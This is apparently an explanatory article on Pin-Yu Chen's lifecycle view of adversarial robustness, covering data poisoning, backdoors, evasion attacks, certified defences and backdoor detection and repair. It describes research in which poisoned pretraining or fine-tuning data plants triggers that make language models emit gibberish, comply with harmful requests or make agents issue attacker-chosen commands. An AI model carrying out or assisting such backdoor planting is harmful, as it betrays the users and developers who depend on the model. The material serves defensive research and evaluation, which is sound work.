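# Pin-Yu Chen on adversarial robustness across the AI lifecycle

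## Background: Chen's case for assessing the whole AI lifecycle

Pin-Yu Chen is a computer scientist at IBM Research who studies adversarial robustness, or how well an AI model performs in the worst case, when someone tries to make it fail. Developers often judge a model after training, by its average accuracy on a set of test examples. Chen thinks this misses too much. Some weaknesses come from the data or the training procedure and can remain in the finished model without lowering its test score. Others appear only when an attacker looks for them. He therefore thinks robustness should be assessed at every stage, from data collection through training to deployment.

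*Holistic Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning Models* (2024), a short survey by Chen and Sijia Liu of Michigan State University, sets out the framework. It covers deep learning, which uses the many-layered neural networks behind modern image recognition and chatbots. The survey groups existing results, including many of Chen and Liu's own, under four headings: attacks, defences, verification (proving that a model's answer cannot change within given limits) and new uses for the same techniques. It contains no new experiments. The survey can show that a large literature fits a lifecycle scheme, but it isn't evidence that following the scheme gives an organisation safer models.

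Chen studied attacks before he worked on AI. The publication list on *Pin-Yu Chen's Webpage* begins with papers from the early 2010s on the spread of malware and attacks on smart electricity grids. He later worked on ways to attack neural networks without seeing inside them, and on scores that estimate a network's robustness without running any particular attack. He is now a principal research scientist at IBM's Thomas J. Watson Research Center, according to the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab's *Pin-Yu Chen*. Liu works on optimisation, robustness and machine unlearning (making a trained model forget chosen data). Michigan State University's staff page, *Sijia Liu*, lists him as a Red Cedar Distinguished Professor, while a profile from the research funder Schmidt Sciences, also titled *Sijia Liu*, lists him as an associate professor, probably from before a promotion. The two have also written a textbook,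 *Introduction to Foundation Models*.

### From a 2021 talk to a conference paper

Before Chen laid out attacks across a model's life, ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, had mapped threats to lifecycle stages in an annex to *AI Cybersecurity Challenges* (December 2020).

Chen's version dates from at least June 2021, when he spoke at a workshop of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). He put the central claim as an inequality in his slides, *Holistic Adversarial Robustness of AI Models* (Chen, 2021): "Accuracy ≠ Adversarial Robustness". His evidence was a benchmark published in 2018, in which he and colleagues compared 18 image classifiers built for ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs. They found a trade-off between accuracy and robustness, so a buyer who picks the most accurate model may get one of the more fragile ones.

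The same slides contain a four-level scale of robustness, modelled on the levels used for self-driving cars. At level 1, testers run the model on test sets prepared in advance, with natural corruption, random noise or changed surroundings. At level 2, they search for the worst inputs they can make with one kind of change, and at level 3 they allow several kinds. Level 4 is robustness to any input. Chen wrote "Ultimate generalization (AGI)" beside level 4, referring to artificial general intelligence, which suggests he thought this level was far off.

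Chen and Liu posted their survey online in February 2022. That autumn Chen gave at least two talks about an "AI model inspector", a proposed process for testing and repairing models throughout their lives. In September he said at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, that he wanted inspecting AI models to become as reliable, standard and easy as inspecting cars (Chen, 2022, *AI Model Inspector*). He gave a talk with the same title to a University of Minnesota seminar on 28 October (*AI Model Inspector*, 2022).

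The survey appeared at the February 2023 annual meeting of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) in Washington. In the proceedings, AAAI (2023) listed it among the "summary papers" of the senior-member track. (The online record is dated July 2024, hence the year above.) In its call for papers for that track, AAAI asked established researchers for "a personal synthetic view of the topic" and told those giving summary talks to include other people's results. Speakers did not need the association's formal rank of Senior Member.

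### Three ways to score one classifier

A spam filter makes the difference between average and worst-case performance concrete. It is a classifier, a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, here "spam" and "not spam". Suppose its developers test it on 1,000 spam emails that they kept out of training, and it catches 990. Its average-case performance on spam is 99%. Write $f(x)$ for the filter's answer to email $x$, and $y$ for the right answer. Then

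$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[f(x_i)=y_i]$$

where the term in the sum is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

Spammers don't send a fixed sample of emails, though. They rewrite a message until it gets through. A worst-case score therefore gives credit for an email only if the filter catches every version of it that the spammer could send. With $\Delta(x)$ for the set of those versions, the original included,

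$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_{x'\in\Delta(x_i)}\mathbf{1}[f(x')=y_i]$$

Suppose, with invented figures, that 600 of the 990 emails the filter caught can be rewritten to get past it. Its robust accuracy is then 39%, while its ordinary accuracy is still 99%. Robust accuracy can never be the higher of the two, because the original email is one of the versions the filter must catch. But ordinary accuracy doesn't show how large the gap is, so Chen wants robust accuracy measured separately.

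Out-of-distribution generalisation means performing well on data that differs in kind from the training data. Suppose the filter learned from English email and the company then opens an office in Brazil. Accuracy may well drop on Portuguese email, even though nobody is attacking the filter. The formula is again the plain average, taken over a different population of emails. Chen counts this kind of generalisation as part of robustness, at level 1 on his scale, but a model can do well on it and still fail badly under attack.

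### The lifecycle and the attacker

Chen and Liu's lifecycle covers data collection, model training and deployment. For the spam filter, developers first collect emails and labels; many of the labels come from users who press a "report spam" button. They then train the model by adjusting its parameters (the numbers inside it) until its answers fit the labels. Finally, they deploy it on live email. An attacker with access to the data can corrupt what the filter learns (data poisoning) or plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a chosen pattern later triggers. An attacker with access only to the finished filter can still alter the emails sent to it (evasion).

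A deployed model may then return to training to take in new data, which makes it hard to treat the stages separately. For example, a spammer with a few thousand free email accounts can mark their own messages "not spam". If those reports feed the next round of training, the spammer has influenced the training data without access to the developers' computers. A thorough test at first release would not have caught the problem, because the false reports had not yet been made.

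Measuring robustness requires deciding what $\Delta(x)$ contains. For example, the spammer might be allowed to change every word, or might have to keep the link because the scam depends on people clicking it. Security researchers specify this in a threat model, a statement of what an attacker knows, can change and wants. Calling a filter robust means little without a threat model, because a filter that withstands swapped letters may fail against a paraphrase.

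The knowledge part of a threat model usually describes how much access the attacker has to the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's design and parameters and can calculate which change to an input will do the most damage. In a black-box attack, the attacker can't see either. Some black-box systems return a confidence score with each answer ("soft-label"), which helps an attacker a good deal, while others return only the answer ("hard-label"). Chen's slides also list a "no-box" case, in which the attacker cannot send trial queries. In a gray-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the design but not the parameters.

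In the NIST talk, Chen also distinguished testers by their access to the model. The developer sees everything and can run white-box attacks adapted to the model's defences. An independent inspector gets white-box or gray-box access, with some details hidden, and runs attacks that are not adapted. The end user has only black-box access. This is a realistic picture of what companies will show to outsiders, but because the inspector runs weaker attacks than the developer, a pass from the inspector is weaker evidence of robustness than one from a developer who tested honestly.

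### How unprepared is industry?

Chen and Liu justify assessing the whole AI lifecycle by pointing to a gap between how people develop AI and how they deploy it. During development, the data don't change and nobody is trying to break the model. To show that industry is not ready for changing data and attacks in deployment, they rely on one survey, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020). Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, all at Microsoft, interviewed the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for security at each of 28 organisations.

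Chen says that 25 of the 28 organisations surveyed did not know how to secure their AI systems. According to the survey paper's introduction, 25 of the 28 lacked the right tools and wanted guidance. In the detailed findings, however, three government bodies gave no satisfactory answer, and of the other 25 organisations, 22 lacked the tools and three did secure their systems. The better figure is therefore 22 of 25, though the percentages are almost the same (88% against 89%). Only five of the 28 claimed a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning.

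The sample is small, with no startups and few organisations based outside the United States and Europe. Ten of the 28 were cybersecurity organisations, which would be expected to be better prepared than most, so on that count the sample probably understates how unprepared industry was. The survey also gives some support to the lifecycle view, because many organisations were deploying models whose earlier stages they had barely seen. Only two built their machine-learning systems from scratch, while sixteen used public toolkits and ten rented machine learning as a service. One respondent expected the provider to supply robust algorithms, and many security analysts assumed that the toolkits were already secure against such attacks.

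The interviews cannot establish how often anyone attacks these systems. One security analyst told the interviewers that the top threats were targeted phishing emails and malware, and that attacks on machine learning looked "futuristic". That may have been a sensible ranking in 2020. When Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues questioned 139 practitioners for *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), they still began from the observation that little was known about such attacks in the real world.

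The weakest part of Chen and Liu's case is a forecast they cite from the research firm Gartner. They write that, according to Gartner, 30% of cyberattacks by 2022 would involve data poisoning, model theft or adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a model). The original prediction, from October 2019, was about 30% of "all AI cyberattacks", and Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020) quotes it correctly. Without the word "AI", the figure becomes a share of all cyberattacks. Gartner's *Top 10 Strategic Technology Trends for 2020* (2020), the booklet that contains the prediction, gives no method or data for the figure. Chen (2024) still showed the shortened version in a talk at National Taiwan University, well after the forecast's 2022 date.

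Better figures are now available from Gartner's (2025) survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders. In the previous twelve months, 29% reported an attack on their organisation's generative-AI infrastructure, and 32% reported an attack on an AI application through its prompt, the text that users type in. These are shares of organisations, while the old forecast concerned shares of attacks, so the closeness of 29 to 30 is a coincidence and doesn't confirm the forecast. Still, the survey results make the description "futuristic" hard to defend today.

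### What "holistic" leaves out

The paper is narrower than its title. Chen and Liu concentrate on poisoning, backdoor and evasion attacks on classifiers. They set aside model theft (copying a model by querying it), membership inference (working out whether a particular record was in the training data) and other leakage of private data. Chen had included a row for the first two in his table of attacks at NIST, so he knew about them. Near the end, Chen and Liu say that the same principles carry over by analogy to tasks other than classification, such as translation and image captioning. They treat robustness in foundation models, the large general-purpose models that others adapt, as future work.

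How much the paper's omissions matter varies between organisations. Siva Kumar and colleagues asked respondents which single attack would hurt their organisation most. Ten chose poisoning and four chose backdoors, while only two chose adversarial examples, which is good support for looking beyond the finished model. But 13 of the 29 recorded answers were attacks outside the paper's main scope: six were model theft, four were model inversion (reconstructing training data from a model) and three were membership inference.

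## Attacks and defences at each stage

### Poisoned training data

Poisoning, which more of Microsoft's interviewees feared than any other attack, also comes earliest in a model's life. The attacker works on the training data alone, by flipping labels, adding or deleting examples, or altering the examples themselves. As Chen and Liu define it, the attacker builds a dataset $D_{\text{poison}}$ so that a model $f_\theta$ (with $\theta$ for its parameters) gets test examples wrong after training on it:

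$$f_\theta(x_{\text{test}}) \neq y_{\text{test}}$$

The error on the training data should meanwhile stay about as low as usual, or the developers would notice. Controlling both errors often requires knowing the model and how its developers train it. In a targeted version, the attacker wants the model to get only certain examples wrong, and can sometimes achieve this with small changes that leave every label correct, so someone checking the labels by hand would find no mistakes.

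Untargeted poisoning makes a model worse across the board, so developers with a clean test set can at least see the damage. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how the damage grows with the amount of poison. They trained matched language models, some on clean text and some on text with a corrupted share $p$, and compared their perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) on clean text. The relative increase in perplexity roughly followed a power law:

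$$\text{damage} \approx C\,p^{\,a}$$

The exponent $a$ was not a whole number, and it drifted with model size and training time. In a smooth model at its best setting, the exponent should be 2, because a little poison moves the parameters by an amount proportional to $p$, and a small move away from the best setting raises the loss by roughly the square of that move. Halder and colleagues get fractional exponents in a simplified model whose data include rare, extreme examples. A stricter cutoff on extreme examples limits the poison's influence but throws away useful information. It is still a hypothesis that this also explains the exponents in real language models.

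Data filtering, the main defence against poisoning, has much the same trade-off. In a version by Tran, Li and Madry (2018) that Chen and Liu cite, developers train the model once, examine the network's internal representation of each example, remove the outliers and retrain. This works only if the poisoned examples have unusual representations, and a strict filter will also remove genuine examples that are unusual.

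### Backdoors and the accuracy test

To plant a backdoor, the attacker adds a fixed pattern, the trigger, to some of the training examples and relabels them with a target answer $t$. The trigger might be a small patch on an image or a particular phrase in a text. With $\tau$ for the trigger, the trained model should meet two conditions:

$$f_\theta(x_{\text{test}}) = y_{\text{test}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad f_\theta(x_{\text{test}}+\tau) = t$$

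The attacker typically needs no knowledge of the model, only a way to get examples into its training data.

An ordinary accuracy test checks only the first condition. The test examples don't contain the trigger, so a backdoored model answers them as a clean model would. Adding more examples doesn't help unless some happen to contain the trigger. A search for the worst small change to an input can also miss the backdoor, because a trigger patch may alter a few pixels by much more than the search allows.

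Trigger reconstruction is a more direct check. Neural Cleanse, a 2019 method that Chen and Liu cite, takes a trained classifier and searches for the smallest pattern that pushes all kinds of inputs into each class. If one class needs a far smaller pattern than the rest, the model probably contains a backdoor to that class, and the pattern approximates the trigger. The method relies on a manageable list of classes and a small, fixed trigger, but Chen and Liu point out that attackers can make the trigger vary with the input. A language model also has no list of classes, so the inspector would have to guess both the trigger phrase and the behaviour it causes.

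### How much poison a language model needs

Researchers used to describe poisoning attacks on language models by the share of the training data that the attacker controls, such as 0.1%. For a large model that share is an enormous amount of text, so large models looked fairly safe. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption by training 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. Larger models got more text, normally about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter. The researchers mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, in which gibberish followed a trigger phrase. A successfully backdoored model would produce gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

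The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents, but the researchers saw no success with 100. Those 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the standard training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The attack worked almost equally well on both, even though the poisoned share was more than 20 times smaller for the largest model.

Souly and colleagues got a similar result when they resumed training a 6.9-billion-parameter model and planted a trigger that switched its output from English to German. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model, so that a trigger made it comply with harmful requests. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack. Adding clean data therefore helps against general damage, which shrinks with the poisoned share, but offers little protection from backdoors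 like these.

Producing gibberish is among the simplest hidden behaviours, though. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they covered a narrow set of backdoors. They also did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives post-training, in which developers turn a raw language model into an assistant. In the language-switching experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

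Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) addressed both questions in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They poisoned only the pretraining text of models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, then used clean data to turn the models into agents that operate a computer through typed commands. The backdoor was designed to make an agent issue a command chosen by the attacker when a trigger appeared. With 0.1% of the pretraining text poisoned and a trigger that can occur naturally in a user's request, the largest agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the test prompts. With a rare, artificial trigger, it did so on 10.5%. Without a trigger, the poisoned models almost never issued the command, and the largest ones averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for a clean model.

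The attack rarely worked straight after pretraining, because the model had not yet learned the conversation format used in deployment. The backdoor emerged after the developers trained the model on clean data to follow instructions. This timing matters for Chen's argument because someone who tested only the pretrained model would have seen little, even if they knew the trigger.

These results don't show that 250 documents would be enough for harder behaviours. Hu and colleagues pretrained on 100 billion tokens, so a 0.1% share is 100 million poisoned tokens, about 240 times as many as in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. At 0.0005%, or 500,000 tokens, the largest model's attack success was still above zero, which is much weaker than reliable success. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter agent. No backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples,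 even where those made up 49% of the data, and success became common from about 1,000. Here too the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share, but more were needed. The number needed probably depends on the behaviour and the stage of training.

It is also unclear whether larger models are more vulnerable. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the natural trigger's success rate rose from 13.1% in the smallest model to 92.7% in the largest. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports the opposite trend for an attack that made models favour one named entity over another. After instruction tuning, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the poison's effect, while one with 1.3 billion kept less than 15%. Both results could be right, since learning a hidden command is quite different from learning a general preference.

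### Evasion and the certified radius

Evasion needs no access to the training data. In an untargeted attack, the aim is to find an $x_{\text{adv}}$ that is similar to $x$ but for which $f_\theta(x_{\text{adv}}) \neq y$. In a targeted attack, the aim is a particular wrong answer, $f_\theta(x_{\text{adv}}) = t$. "Similar" needs a precise meaning, and the usual approach is to add a change $\delta$ to the input and limit its size:

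$$\min_{\delta}\; g(\delta) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon,\quad x+\delta\in[0,1]^d$$

Here $g$ is the attacker's loss, which is low when the model is wrong, and $\epsilon$ is the attacker's budget. The last condition keeps the input valid, for example by keeping the brightness of every pixel in range. The value of $p$ determines how the change is measured. The measure is the largest change to any one feature when $p=\infty$, the straight-line distance when $p=2$, and the sum of the sizes of all the changes when $p=1$. A black-box attacker cannot calculate the most damaging change directly, but can estimate it by sending many slightly different queries, as Chen and colleagues did in an attack they published in 2017.

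A linear classifier with two features is simple enough to solve by hand. Give it weights $(2,-1)$ and no bias, so that its score is $2x_1 - x_2$, and let it answer "spam" when the score is positive. The input $(0.5,\,0.4)$ has a score of $1.0-0.4=0.6$. Suppose the attacker may change each feature by at most $\epsilon$. The best move is to lower the first feature by $\epsilon$, which takes $2\epsilon$ off the score, and to raise the second by $\epsilon$, which takes off another $\epsilon$. The boundary is at zero:

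$$0.6 - 3\epsilon = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \epsilon = \frac{0.6}{3} = 0.2$$

The attacked input is $(0.3,\,0.6)$, and its score is $0.6-0.6=0$. No change of less than 0.2 per feature can reach the boundary, so 0.2 is also the certified radius, meaning that the model's answer provably stays the same for any smaller change. The radius depends on how one measures the change. It is $0.6/\sqrt{5}\approx 0.27$ by straight-line distance and 0.3 by the sum of the absolute changes, where the most efficient attack changes only the first feature.

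For a linear model, one calculation gives both the best attack and the proof that no smaller attack exists. In a deep network, these are separate problems. A successful attack shows that the radius is no larger than the change it used, but a failed attack doesn't prove a radius, since a better attacker might succeed. Proving a radius requires showing that no change within it succeeds. This is hard because in a common type of network, each unit either passes its signal on or blocks it, and the network behaves like a different linear model for each on-off pattern. Twenty units allow $2^{20}$ patterns, about a million, and large networks have far more units.

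Finding the exact radius is NP-complete, so the worst-case work is expected to grow exponentially with the size of the network. Verification methods therefore usually replace each unit with simpler upper and lower bounds and carry these through the layers. The guarantee is still valid, but the bounds get looser with each layer, so the proven radius can be far smaller than the true one. Chen and Liu call scaling to large networks a major challenge. Chen's CLEVER score is fast because it estimates the radius without proving it.

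### Training against the worst case

Adversarial training is the main defence against evasion, and Chen and Liu call it the strongest defence so far among those without a proof. Developers train the model on the worst inputs they can find:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\max_{\|\delta_i\|_p\le\epsilon}\;\text{loss}\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

The inner step holds the model fixed and searches, within the allowed changes to each training example, for the one that raises the loss most. The outer step then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on those altered examples, and training alternates between the two. In the linear example with a budget of 0.1, the inner step cuts the score from 0.6 to 0.3. The outer step can raise that score by making the model rely less on the weights an attacker can exploit.

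Nobody can solve the inner step exactly for a deep network, so developers usually approximate it with projected gradient descent, an attack that takes repeated small steps in the most damaging direction and returns to the allowed region whenever a step leaves it. This requires a lot of computation because every training step includes an attack. The trained model has no guarantee against stronger attacks or against changes of another kind or size, and it usually loses some accuracy on ordinary inputs.

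Other defences seemed to work until they faced an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence. Chen and Liu describe attackers and defenders repeatedly responding to each other. Many defences seemed successful, often because they only hid the information that standard attacks use. Chen and Liu want developers to test each defence against the best available adaptive attack.

Randomised smoothing does come with a proof. The defender makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each, runs the model on all of them and takes a majority vote. A small change to the input shifts the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so it cannot overturn a large majority. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) showed that if the leading class wins a share $q>\tfrac12$ of the votes, then the certified radius in straight-line distance is at least

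$$r = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(q)$$

where $\sigma$ is the amount of noise and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With $\sigma=0.25$ and 99% of the votes, $r$ is about 0.58. The method works on any classifier, whatever is inside it, which avoids the problem of on-off patterns. In return, each answer takes many runs of the model, and more noise makes the model less accurate. The defender also has to estimate $q$ from a sample of votes, so the guarantee holds only with high probability.

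Changes to a model's weights can also make it fail. Developers often round the weights to save memory, and low-power hardware can flip stored bits. In the linear example, suppose the input stays at $(0.5,\,0.4)$ but each weight may change by up to $\eta$. The score can then fall by $0.5\eta+0.4\eta$, so it can reach zero at $\eta=0.6/0.9\approx 0.67$. This is the evasion calculation with the weights and inputs swapped. Robustness results from before compression may not hold for the compressed model, so developers have good reason to test the version they will deploy.

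### A repair that depends on earlier training

Chen co-wrote a paper that tests whether the stages affect one another. In *Effective Backdoor Mitigation in Vision-Language Models Depends on the Pre-training Objective* (2023, revised January 2025), Verma, Bhatt and colleagues asked whether a backdoor repair works equally well on models trained in different ways. They studied CLIP-type models, which learn from captioned images and classify a new image by comparing it with written descriptions.

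The researchers trained some models only to match images with their captions. They trained others on a stronger objective, which added matching each image, and each caption, with an altered copy of itself. They used datasets of 3 million and 6 million pairs. In 0.05% of the pairs they pasted a small patch onto the image and changed the caption to refer to a banana. Every model learned the backdoor, classifying more than 99% of images with the patch as bananas.

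Verma and colleagues used CleanCLIP, which Bansal and colleagues introduced in 2023, for the repair. The method fine-tunes a suspect model on a small clean dataset, here 100,000 pairs, with both kinds of matching. Verma and colleagues counted a model as clean if the patch worked at most 5% of the time. They tried many learning rates and recorded the most accurate clean model they found.

| Training pairs | Objective | Accuracy before repair | Accuracy after repair | Relative change |
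|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 million | Captions only | 16.00% | 16.49% | +3% |
| 3 million | Captions and altered copies | 17.04% | 14.16% | −17% |
| 6 million | Captions only | 23.76% | 24.04% | +1% |
| 6 million | Captions and altered copies | 23.86% | 13.05% | −45% |

The pattern held in other set-ups. When the researchers planted the backdoor by fine-tuning an existing CLIP model with about 60% accuracy, the repair removed 17% of that accuracy under the simpler objective and 33% under the stronger one. With a vision transformer, a different network design, the losses were 30% and 41%.

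The repair was also harder to manage under the stronger objective. Models trained on captions alone settled into a clean and accurate state, so a developer could keep fine-tuning. With the stronger objective, the best model appeared partway through, and further fine-tuning could lower the accuracy and bring the backdoor back. A developer who doesn't know the trigger can't test for the backdoor and so can't tell when to stop. Even five poisoned pairs among the 100,000 clean ones badly weakened the repair for both kinds of model.

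The success of this repair varied with the training objective in every comparison, but it is less certain that the objective was the cause. Verma and colleagues used batches of 256 examples for the simpler objective and 128 for the stronger one. Batch size matters in this kind of training because the model learns by telling the right caption from the others in the batch. A comparison with equal batch sizes would show whether the objective made the difference.

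The explanation is also uncertain. The researchers tested whether the repair fails because it repeats an objective that the model has already trained on. They added a new objective to the repair, which made the model sort images into groups, and the backdoor survived. They concluded that the stronger objective plants the backdoor more firmly, but a different new objective might still work. Singh, Croce and Hein (2026) have since proposed another fine-tuning method for removing backdoors from CLIP models in *Perturb and Recover*, and its success may not depend on training in the same way.

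Verma and colleagues advise developers who train on web data to use the simpler objective, accepting slightly lower accuracy so that a later repair can work. This is a practical example of lifecycle thinking, because developers plan during training for a repair they may never need. The case is weaker for vision transformers, which still had a 30% loss of accuracy after the repair when trained with the simpler objective.

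## Inspecting and repairing a model throughout its life

Verma and colleagues advise developers to choose a training objective with later repair in mind, which is a form of planning for maintenance. In *AI Maintenance* (2023), Chen and Payel Das, a colleague at IBM Research, propose more generally that AI models get regular inspection and servicing, as cars do. IBM Research had already compared AI to cars in *Preparing deep learning for the real world* (2021), which called for collision tests, safety certificates and warranties for AI.

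Chen and Das put a check at each transition in the lifecycle. Data sanitisation comes between data collection and training, when developers look for wrong or suspicious examples to correct or delete. Performance validation comes between training and deployment, and is meant to find and reduce any gap between the model's performance in development and in use. Continuous monitoring follows deployment. If performance drops or strange inputs arrive, developers collect new data or update the model, and the cycle starts again.

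Monitoring has the best support from real incidents. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), NIST's taxonomy of attacks by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, lists three poisoning cases: Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which Microsoft took down after less than 24 hours in 2016; Gmail's spam filter, to which attackers sent millions of emails; and the malware-scanning service VirusTotal. In each case, as in the earlier spam-filter example, the attackers supplied the poisoned data after the first release.

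The car comparison is weaker in two respects. A deployed model's parameters don't wear out as car parts do, so the need for repeated inspection depends on how fast the data and the known attacks change. An attacker can also read about a test and design around it, which has no equivalent in a brake inspection.

### One model through the inspector

In his CSIRO talk, Chen imagined someone publishing an image classifier with 95% accuracy and asked how a user could know it had no backdoor. The AI model inspector would first ask the operator what data and model went into training, how people will use the model, how much users can see of it, and which risks matter most. The answers can affect the repair, because the backdoor repair that Verma and colleagues tested worked better for some training objectives than for others.

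The next step is passive testing on representative data, which a backdoored model will probably pass. In *Practical Detection of Trojan Neural Networks*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained 85 backdoored and 85 clean image classifiers. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the least accurate backdoored model scored 90.5% and the least accurate clean one 92.6%. On traffic signs, the least accurate backdoored model scored slightly higher than the least accurate clean one.

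The inspector therefore also generates new inputs to search for failures. Chen and Das see this as the main difference from documents such as model cards, which describe a model without probing it. For backdoors, they recommend the detector built by Wang and colleagues, including Chen and Liu. It needs the model's weights and a few clean images, but not the training data or the trigger.

The detector takes each class $k$ in turn and runs two searches. One looks for a single pattern that changes the model's answer on all images outside class $k$ but leaves images in class $k$ alone. The other looks for a separate pattern for each image that pushes it into class $k$. If a backdoor leads to class $k$, both searches tend to find the same shortcut, and the two altered versions of an image produce similar activity inside the network. With $r$ for the activity in the network's second-to-last stage,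 the detector measures this similarity for image $i$ as

$$v_i^{(k)}=\cos\big(r(x_i^{\text{shared}}),\;r(x_i^{\text{own}})\big)$$

The values are close to 1 for the attacker's target class and scattered around 0 for other classes. The inspector takes, say, the median over the images for each class and flags the model if any median exceeds a threshold.

| Detector and decision rule | Backdoored models flagged | Clean models cleared |
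|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, fixed threshold of 0.7 | 82 of 85 | 84 of 85 |
| Wang and colleagues, automatic outlier rule | 74 of 85 | 67 of 85 |
| Neural Cleanse, automatic outlier rule | 48 of 85 | 54 of 85 |

The second and third rows are the fairer comparison, since both use the same kind of rule. The new detector is still clearly better, but it raises 18 false alarms. False alarms matter because most models are presumably clean. If 10 of 1,000 downloaded models had backdoors (an invented figure), the automatic rule would catch about 9 of them and wrongly flag about 210 clean ones. The fixed threshold would wrongly flag only about 12, but an inspector may not know where to set it for an unfamiliar kind of model.

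When Wang and colleagues poisoned only 0.5% of the training images, rather than at least 10% as before, the trigger worked 30% of the time, and the chance that the detector would rank a backdoored model above a clean one fell from 0.99 to 0.82. Such a trigger is still useful to an attacker who can try again.

For the repair, Chen and Das turn to Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness*. The method starts from two networks of the same design, with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, and fits a curve of models between them:

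$$\phi(t)=(1-t)^2w_1+2t(1-t)\,\theta+t^2w_2$$

Both end points may have backdoors. The repairer adjusts only the bend, $\theta$, using clean data, then picks a model a short way along the curve. At $t=0.1$, that model is 81% the first network, 18% the bend and 1% the second network. If there is only one suspect model, a fine-tuned copy of it can serve as the other end point.

Before the repair, one CIFAR-10 model had 85% accuracy on clean images, and the trigger almost always worked. Zhao and colleagues used 2,500 clean images to repair it, which raised accuracy to 88% and cut the trigger's success rate to 1.1%. With only 50 clean images, the trigger worked 2.5% of the time, but accuracy fell to 63%. Wang and colleagues' detector used 50 images on the same dataset, five per class, so an inspector may have enough data to find a backdoor but far too little to remove it without a large loss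 of accuracy.

Finally, the inspector repeats the same checks and returns the model. Verma and colleagues saw backdoors return during further fine-tuning, so the inspector should retest after the last change to the weights. Chen and Das report no experiment on the whole sequence, and the detector has only been shown to work on a narrow range of models. According to Vassilev and colleagues, most backdoor defences target convolutional networks that classify images, and triggers with a fixed pattern.

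Chen and Das's other example is inspecting suspicious inputs to a deployed model. The inspector might compare an input with the training data or check it against known rules. For instance, speech has a consistent structure over time that an adversarial recording may lack. These checks are a sensible extra layer, but they don't avoid the original difficulty. Vassilev and colleagues cite a proof by Tramèr that detecting adversarial examples is equivalent to classifying them robustly.

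### Six levels of robustness

Chen and Das also expand the four-level scale from Chen's 2021 talk. They add a level 0 for ordinary training and a level 5 for human values. Level 4 used to mean robustness to any input but now covers only known risks.

| Level | Chen and Das's description | Evidence that could support it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No robustness (standard training) | Ordinary test accuracy |
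| 1 | Generalisation under distribution shifts | Fixed test sets with changed conditions |
| 2 | Robustness against a single risk | A search for the worst case of one kind, within a stated attack budget |
| 3 | Robustness against multiple risks | The same search for each chosen risk, on the same model |
| 4 | Universal robustness to known risks | The same for every known risk, including combinations |
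| 5 | Human-aligned and augmented robustness | No clear test |

Chen and Das specify only that a fixed dataset is probably enough to test level 1 and that level 2 and above need active probing. The other tests follow from their definitions of the levels. Chen and Das set no passing scores, so two inspectors could put the same model at different levels if they allowed attacks of different sizes. The order of the levels is also questionable, because a model could withstand small malicious changes to its inputs (level 2) and still fail when the lighting changes (level 1).

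Level 4 can't be verified in full. For most risks the inspector can only run attacks, which can't prove robustness, and Vassilev and colleagues write that proof methods need a lot of computation and don't yet scale to today's large models. Some known risks may have no test at all. Their taxonomy describes backdoors that are undetectable in theory, though nobody had yet shown that they were practical. The list of known risks also grows with every new attack, so a model could lose its level without changing. An inspector could honestly certify that a model withstood a particular list of attacks, of stated strength, on a given date. Such a certificate would be useful, but it is closer to level 3.

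Level 5 is even vaguer. It requires the model to follow human-centred values and user feedback and to add new kinds of robustness automatically. Chen and Das don't say whose values count or how an inspector would measure either ability.

### The dispute over CLEVER

A robustness score that needs no attack would make inspection much easier. Chen and colleagues proposed one, CLEVER, which Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, introduced. It estimates a size below which no change to an input can alter the model's answer. Let $s_c(x)$ be the model's score for its chosen class and $s_j(x)$ the score for a rival. If the lead of $c$ over $j$ can shrink no faster than $L_j$ per unit of change, then no change smaller than

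$$\min_{j\neq c}\frac{s_c(x)-s_j(x)}{L_j}$$

can overturn the answer. In the earlier linear example, the lead was 0.6 and the steepest possible fall was 3 per unit of change to each feature. The formula gives $0.6/3=0.2$, which is the exact certified radius.

The slope of a deep network varies, and $L_j$ must be the steepest slope anywhere near the input. Because it is impossible to check every point, Weng and colleagues took 500 batches of 1,024 random points near each image, kept the steepest slope in each batch, and used extreme value statistics to estimate the true maximum. Underestimating $L_j$ makes the score too high.

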